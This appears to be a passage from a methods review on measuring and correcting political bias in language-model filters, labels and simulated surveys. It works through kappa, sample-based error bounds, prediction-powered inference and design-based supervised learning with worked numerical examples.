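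A filter for political slant needs a definition of balance. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, the judge's instructions define it relative to two anchor texts, one left-wing and one right-wing. The judge rates each response from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor), and 3 means balanced. The rating therefore depends on the anchors. For example, if they were at −8 and 4 on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), the balanced point would be −2. A project that used another standard of neutrality, such as agreement with public opinion, would remove different texts. A filter can also be used to keep slanted text, as when Agiza and colleagues had Llama 3 filter posts for a chosen ideology.

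Slant filters can also be biased. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two classifiers that Ceron and colleagues used on training text, recognised 51% of left-leaning news articles and 73% of right-leaning ones. Suppose a researcher uses it to remove partisan articles from a collection with 1,000 on each side. Assuming it never mistakes one side for the other, about 490 left-leaning and 270 right-leaning articles would remain, so the filtered collection would lean left. *Left, Right, or Center?* found that models were poor to moderate at rating political bias and tended to choose "center" too often.

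### What to report

A paper should give the filter's name, its exact version and the date of use, because providers can change a filter without notice and other researchers may then be unable to reproduce the results. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) warn that users of the Perspective API could not call earlier versions. When Pozzobon's team rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API*. A similar problem arises with OpenAI's moderation service if a researcher requests the "latest" model, since that name stays the same when the model changes.

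Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to another tool. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and has some of the same weaknesses, such as treating profanity as toxic whatever the intent. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers for new projects. They have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still compare new tools with it.

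The paper should also state the threshold, how the researchers chose it, and which categories of content they removed. If the filter was a word list, the paper should include the list. If it was a judge model, the paper should include the full prompt and settings. It should give the number of texts before and after filtering for each side and topic, and the false alarm rate for each side, measured on a labelled sample. If the researchers keep the removed texts, with restricted access if necessary, others can check those figures. The original team can also repeat the main analysis with the wrongly removed texts restored, to see whether the filter affected the result.

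## Expert review and statistical correction

Reviewers can notice faults that a toxicity filter misses, such as a polite question based on a false claim. They can read all of a small collection, but for a large one they can read a random sample and estimate how many faults remain. Researchers can also use reviewers' labels to correct an overall figure, such as the share of tweets that oppose abortion.

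### Reviewing every text

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, needed thousands of political questions for groups of British participants to discuss. They wrote 152 by hand and had Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, generate more from random sets of ten. Their software kept each new question that was longer than 15 characters, contained the word "should" and did not repeat an earlier one. When they had 3,500, they read them all and excluded any question that:

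- made no sense
- used technical terms that most people would not know
- might provoke extremist views or discriminatory attitudes, especially towards protected groups
- proposed violence against a person or group
- asked what other countries or populations should do
- was too specific or too broad for reasonable disagreement
- contained a false presupposition.

The reviewers kept 2,922 questions and removed 578, or 16.5%. Most of the removal rules cover faults that a toxicity filter is not designed to detect. During the discussions, participants could press a button to report harmful content. Across 746 groups, they pressed it nine times, each time by mistake. This is encouraging, although some participants may have seen offensive text without reporting it.

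The rules suited a study that put strangers into group discussions, but they would work badly for some other projects. For example, the rule on discriminatory attitudes covers traits such as religion, race, sexual orientation and gender reassignment, so applying it to a survey on transgender rights could remove many of the most relevant questions.

*ChatGPT and Bard Responses to Polarizing Questions* (Goyal, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) used more specialised reviewers for an easier task. Each expert had published at least ten peer-reviewed papers on political polarization. Two of them independently listed polarizing US topics and discussed their lists, and a third settled any disagreements. The team then took 200 questions on each of the 12 topics from Quora, a question-and-answer website. The experts checked the questions for relevance, with 87% agreement, and the team replaced the irrelevant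 ones.

Relevance is a weaker test than the rules Bakker and colleagues used. Goyal and colleagues print one sample question that includes the claim that police brutality in the US is "out of control", and another, on single-payer healthcare, that refers to "the two payer healthcare system". Both are on topic, but a reviewer looking for false or confused premises might have questioned them.

Some researchers review their own material. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to write opinion questions on 20 topics, then checked the questions for grammar, relevance and accuracy. Those criteria do not include political balance. If agreeing were the progressive answer to most questions on a topic, a model that tends to agree with everything would look progressive. Researchers also know what their own questions are supposed to mean, so they can miss an ambiguity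 that would confuse a new reader.

### Reviewing a sample

Few teams can read a collection as large as TwinViews, with its 13,855 pairs. If a share $p$ of the pairs is faulty, the chance that a random sample of $n$ pairs contains no faulty ones is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the fault rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

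because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If reviewers find no faults in 300 random pairs, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. In a collection the size of TwinViews, that still allows about 139 bad pairs. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or about 14 pairs, they would have to read 3,000 pairs without finding a fault. An audit that omits its sample size, as the TwinViews audit did, permits no such bound.

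Finding a few faults raises the bound. It is about $4.7/n$ with one fault in the sample and about $6.3/n$ with two, or 1.6% and 2.1% for 300 pairs.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only 80%, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with a fault rate of up to 1.25%, or about 173 bad pairs. A clean sample also gives little information about any single topic. If only 15 of the 300 pairs are about gun control, up to 18% of the gun-control pairs could be faulty. Researchers who care about a particular topic therefore need a larger sample from it.

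People usually check a model's labels to find out how accurate they are. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) suggests labelling 250 to 1,250 random texts by hand, more than the 100 to 300 that Hilbig advises. For a model that is 85% accurate, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2.3 percentage points with 250 texts and 1.0 with 1,250. The paper recommends using some of these texts to find the model's mistakes and improve its instructions, and the rest for the final test. Testing on the same texts would overstate the model's accuracy, because the instructions were adjusted to fit them.

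### Measuring agreement between reviewers

When two people review the same texts, researchers often report how often they agree. This can be misleading if nearly all the texts are acceptable. Suppose two reviewers read 100 statements:

| | Reviewer B: acceptable | Reviewer B: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: acceptable** | 85 | 5 |
| **Reviewer A: faulty** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 statements. But each accepted 90% of them, and two people who did that at random would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

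$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The 87% agreement in Goyal's study needs the same caution. If each expert had judged 90% of the questions relevant, 87% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.28.

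Bakker and colleagues used weighted kappa to find careless participants. Each participant rated every statement twice on a seven-point scale, and kappa measured how closely the two ratings agreed, treating small differences as less serious than large ones. The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who scored below 0.6, about a third of participants. This removes people who answer at random, but not people with a consistent bias.

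Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose 40 of 100 right-leaning statements are caricatures that few conservatives would accept. Two liberal reviewers with the same mistaken idea of conservatism might reject the same five caricatures and accept the other 95 statements. Their kappa would be 1, which means perfect agreement, but 35 caricatures would remain in the data.

### Reviewers' politics

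There is good evidence that people's politics affect how they read political texts. *EVINCE* (2024) describes a 2016 study in which both Democrats and Republicans rated each news article. Republicans often saw reports of Republican scandals as biased against their party, while Democrats saw them as neutral. Members of a single-party panel could therefore have agreed with each other about whether the coverage was fair, but disagreed with a panel from the other party. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) cites similar evidence that party affiliation affects how annotators label political positions. Coders may not notice this effect, according to *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024).

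A classifier can learn the political differences between the people who label its training data. For *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled comments on LGBTQ+ news, and the researchers trained a separate model on each group's labels. The models agreed with one another more than the raters did, but the effect of party was still visible. In some examples, the model trained on Republicans' labels reproduced those raters' opposition to including transgender people.

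In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), a politically mixed group of annotators labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. The annotators' party significantly affected how they classified a comment's subject, but had no significant effect when they judged whether the writer had been vaccinated or regretted it.

Kappa did not reveal the party difference in that study. When annotators labeled the subject of comments, kappa was 0.51 between Democrats and Republicans, the same as among all annotators. Annotators disagree for many reasons, so a modest difference between parties can fail to show up in kappa. Researchers should therefore also compare how often each party's reviewers use each label.

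A panel of two liberals and one conservative includes both sides, but the liberals decide any majority vote on which they agree. Having equal numbers from each side prevents this, and reporting each side's labels separately shows where they differ. For generated statements, researchers can also require that reviewers from the side a statement represents agree that it expresses their view fairly.

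### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

Correcting a model's labels looks like less work than labelling from scratch. *AgoraSpeech* (Sermpezis, Karamanidis and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to label 5,279 paragraphs from speeches in Greece's 2023 election campaigns. Journalists then reviewed the labels for tone, topic and sentiment, and a political scientist reviewed those for polarization and populism. The reviewers saw the model's label and changed it if they disagreed. The table compares the share of labels they left unchanged with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

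| Task | Model's labels left unchanged | Always choosing the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism or political agenda | 89% | 61% |
| Topic (33 options) | 61% | 25% |
| Sentiment | 93% | 40% |
| Polarization | 88% | 88% |
| Populism | 93% | 97% |

The review showed that GPT-3.5 was worse at detecting populism than a program that labelled every paragraph "no/low", and that it tended to label text as populist where the expert did not. The reviewers also read the original Greek, so they could catch errors caused by the machine translation given to the model. For sentiment, however, the researchers deleted the scores that reviewers disputed instead of replacing them. This left 343 paragraphs without a score, and these are probably harder to judge than the rest.

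The percentages of unchanged labels may overstate the model's accuracy, because people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 crowd workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main experiment, workers assigned up to 20 labels to each of 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccination and community health in New York. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

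The workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81–87% with them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Reviewers who see the same suggestions can therefore reach a high kappa by agreeing with the model.

The suggestions also made the model look better and changed the findings about vaccination. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its plain-text suggestions. The number of excerpts in which someone seemed to base their vaccination decision on data rose from 4 to 19. Workers took at least as long with the suggestions as without them, perhaps partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

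Some of the accepted suggestions may have been correct labels that the workers would otherwise have missed. The experiment had no expert labels to check them against, and experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers. But labels that depend on the model's answer cannot be used to test that answer independently. Reviewers can avoid this by recording their own labels before they see the model's.

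### Correcting an overall figure

Independent expert labels can also correct a model's estimate. Suppose a model labels 44% of 20,000 tweets as opposing abortion. Experts then label a random sample of 500 of those tweets and classify 67% as opposed, compared with the model's 45% for the same sample. The model's figure is 22 points too low on the sample, so adding 22 points to its overall figure gives a corrected estimate of 66%.

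The result is 66% and not 67% because the sample happened to contain slightly more tweets that the model labels as opposed (45%, compared with 44% overall). In symbols, if $f_i$ is the model's label for text $i$ and $y_i$ the expert's, each 1 for "opposed" and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j),$$

where the first sum covers all $N$ texts and the second covers the $n$ texts in the expert sample. Survey statisticians have long used this estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Its standard error is approximately

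$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{y-f}$ is the variance of the differences between expert and model labels, and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the model's labels. The method does not require the model to be accurate, but a more accurate model gives a narrower interval.

Suppose that in 24% of the example's sampled tweets, the model missed opposition that experts had labelled, and that in another 2% it wrongly labelled the tweet as opposed. The variance of the differences is then $0.26 - 0.22^2 = 0.21$, and the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 62% to 70%. Treating the model's labels as correct would have given a much narrower interval, 43.3–44.7%, that is far from the truth.

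However, the 500 expert labels alone would also have given a standard error of 2.1 points. The model's 20,000 labels added almost no precision because they were so often wrong. If the model had missed only 4% and wrongly labelled 2%, the standard error would have been 1.1 points, and matching that without the model would have taken about 1,700 expert labels.

An inaccurate model can even make the basic method less precise than expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the model's labels a weight $\lambda$:

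$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda(\bar f_N - \bar f_n),$$

where $\bar y_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are the average expert and model labels in the sample, and $\bar f_N$ is the model's average over the whole collection. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the expert labels, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the estimate above. The method chooses the weight from the data. In the example with the inaccurate model, the best weight is about 0.5, which lowers the standard error from 2.1 to 1.8 points.

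### How many expert labels, and from where

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many expert labels a study needs. Researchers who ignore the model's labels collect more expert labels than they need, while those who treat the model's labels as correct collect too few. With the basic method, an interval of plus or minus 3 points would require about 950 expert labels with the inaccurate model above and about 270 with the better one. Researchers can estimate the error rates from a small pilot before deciding how many labels to collect.

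Stolwijk and colleagues argue that correction methods of this kind work only for small to medium-sized samples. The formula partly supports this, since expanding a collection from 20,000 texts to two million barely improves precision if the number of expert labels stays at 500. But the correction removes the model's systematic error in a collection of any size.

Researchers must draw the expert sample at random from the same collection. If the experts labelled only long, explicit tweets, where the model's figure is just 5 points too low, the corrected estimate would be 49% instead of 66%. A sample of tweets from 2024 could similarly give the wrong correction for tweets from 2026. Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that the model's labels do not depend on the expert sample, so researchers should not use the same 500 texts to improve the prompt.

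When a study compares groups, each group's figure needs its own correction. In the earlier example of hate-speech labels, liberal and conservative posts were equally hateful, but the model's figures for them differed by 4.75 points. Subtracting the average error from both figures would leave that false difference unchanged. Experts need to label enough posts from each group to measure the model's error on that group.

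### Design-based supervised learning

Political scientists often want to use labels in a regression, for instance to test whether a party's candidates became more hostile after an election. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning for such studies. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose texts for expert review at random, with a known probability for each text.
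2. Train a simple statistical model on the reviewed texts to predict the expert label from the language model's label and other information, such as the party.
3. Combine the predictions with the expert labels to calculate an adjusted label for every text.
4. Use the adjusted labels in the regression.

To keep the predictions honest, researchers split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, give the adjusted label as

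$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - \hat g_i),$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the predicted expert label, $\pi_i$ is the probability of review, and $R_i$ is 1 if experts reviewed the text and 0 if they did not.

Suppose experts review 500 of 20,000 texts, so $\pi_i = 0.025$, and the prediction for a text is 0.4. If nobody reviewed the text, its adjusted label is 0.4. If an expert labelled it 1, the adjusted label is $0.4 + 0.6/0.025 = 24.4$, and if an expert labelled it 0, it is −15.6. Values like 24.4 and −15.6 make no sense for a single text, but each reviewed text stands for 40 texts, so the prediction errors cancel on average. The standard error of the overall share is the standard deviation of the adjusted labels divided by $\sqrt N$, and regressions use standard errors that allow for the same variation. The method corrects overall results, but not the labels of individual texts.

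The probability of expert review can vary between posts. If hate speech is rare, experts can review 20% of the posts that the model flagged and 1% of the rest, and the formula adjusts for the difference. But every post needs some chance of review. If experts checked only flagged posts, researchers could not tell from the data how much hate speech the model had missed.

In tests on 18 labelling tasks, the method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. It can work with very few expert labels, though less reliably. According to *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), intervals based on 25 expert labels contained the true value more than 86% of the time on every task, even where the language model was inaccurate. That is a good result for so few labels, but it may fall short of the usual 95%. In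 the tests by Baumann and colleagues, statistical corrections reduced false differences but caused more real ones to be missed.

### Errors in the expert labels

These corrections move an estimate towards the expert labels, so errors in those labels carry over. Chew and Williams simulated collections of 50,000 texts in which two people labelled a random tenth. Some texts were hard for everyone, so the two often made the same mistake. In a regression where the true coefficient was 1, estimates that treated the human labels as correct were 0.41 to 0.85 too low, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true value. Using the majority label did not fix this, because the shared mistakes remained.

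The overall share of positive texts was much less affected. With the majority label, it was off by less than one percentage point on average. But the 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time in the easiest scenario and 43% in the hardest.

Chew and Williams propose a second round of review, in which an adjudicator decides the correct label for a random part of the human-labeled sample. These decisions correct the first reviewers' labels, which in turn correct the model's. Adjudicators can concentrate on texts where the reviewers disagreed, but must also check some where the reviewers agreed, because reviewers sometimes make the same mistake. When the first reviewers' labels contained useful information, the method had 10–17% less error than one that used only the adjudicated labels.

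The method assumes that the adjudicator is right. If a liberal adjudicator makes the same mistakes as a panel of liberal reviewers, the estimate will move towards their shared view, and its confidence interval will not reflect this bias. The evidence on reviewers' politics therefore applies to adjudicators too.

### Correcting simulated surveys

Prediction-powered inference can also correct a simulated survey if some real people answer the same questions. A model predicts the answers of these people and of a larger group with known traits, and researchers use its errors for the people who answered to correct the survey's results. But researchers often use simulated respondents because they have no real answers to a new question.

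Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, use earlier surveys instead. For each past question, they subtract the simulated result from the real one, then use the range of these gaps to adjust the simulated result for the new question. Suppose a simulated survey finds 58% support for a policy, and researchers have 39 past questions. For a 90% interval, the simplest version of the method takes the second-lowest and second-highest gaps. If these are −12 and +3 points, the interval is 46–61%.

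That interval is meant to contain the result a real survey of similar size would have found. The full method widens it to allow for sampling error in both the real and the simulated surveys, so that it covers opinion in the whole population. Even the simplest version of the method needs at least 19 past questions to give a 90% interval with finite limits.

Tan and Zrnic tested the method on thermometer ratings from the American National Election Studies, which ChatGPT had simulated. They estimated the average rating that Democrats, Republicans and independents each gave to eleven groups, for a total of 33 averages. They used the gaps between the simulated and real ratings in 2016 to correct the simulated ratings for 2020. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real contained the true average in one of the 33 cases (3%). The corrected intervals contained it in 97% of cases, above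 the target of 85%.

The corrected intervals were very wide, however, with a median width of 29.8 points on the 100-point scale. If ratings vary by about 20 points from person to person, surveying half a dozen randomly chosen people would give an 85% interval of similar width. The correction gave an accurate measure of the uncertainty, but it also showed that the simulation had provided little information about public opinion.

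A second test used GPT-4o to simulate approval of the US president in Pew surveys between 2017 and 2024. Each of the 48 tasks was to estimate approval in one region at one time, among both the president's party and the opposing party. The uncorrected intervals failed on all 48, because GPT-4o overstated approval in the president's party and understated it in the opposing party. The corrected intervals succeeded on all 48, with average widths of 44 and 20 points. They also succeeded on all eight tasks from the two latest surveys when the researchers corrected them using only earlier surveys.

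The method assumes task exchangeability, meaning that the new question and the past ones are like random draws from the same set, so the new gap is equally likely to fall anywhere among the old ones. This is plausible for presidential approval, which Pew measures repeatedly with the same wording, but much less plausible for a new issue. For example, the digital-twin system THESEUS was much more accurate on presidential approval than on newer or less prominent questions. Intervals based on gaps from approval questions would be far too narrow for these other questions.

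Researchers must also use the same model and the same kind of prompt for past and new questions, because changing either can change the gaps. Tan and Zrnic let researchers give more weight to past questions that resemble the new one, and they show that the guarantee weakens as the assumption becomes less accurate.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across questions. A method that is right 90% of the time overall could be right more often for large groups and less often for small ones.
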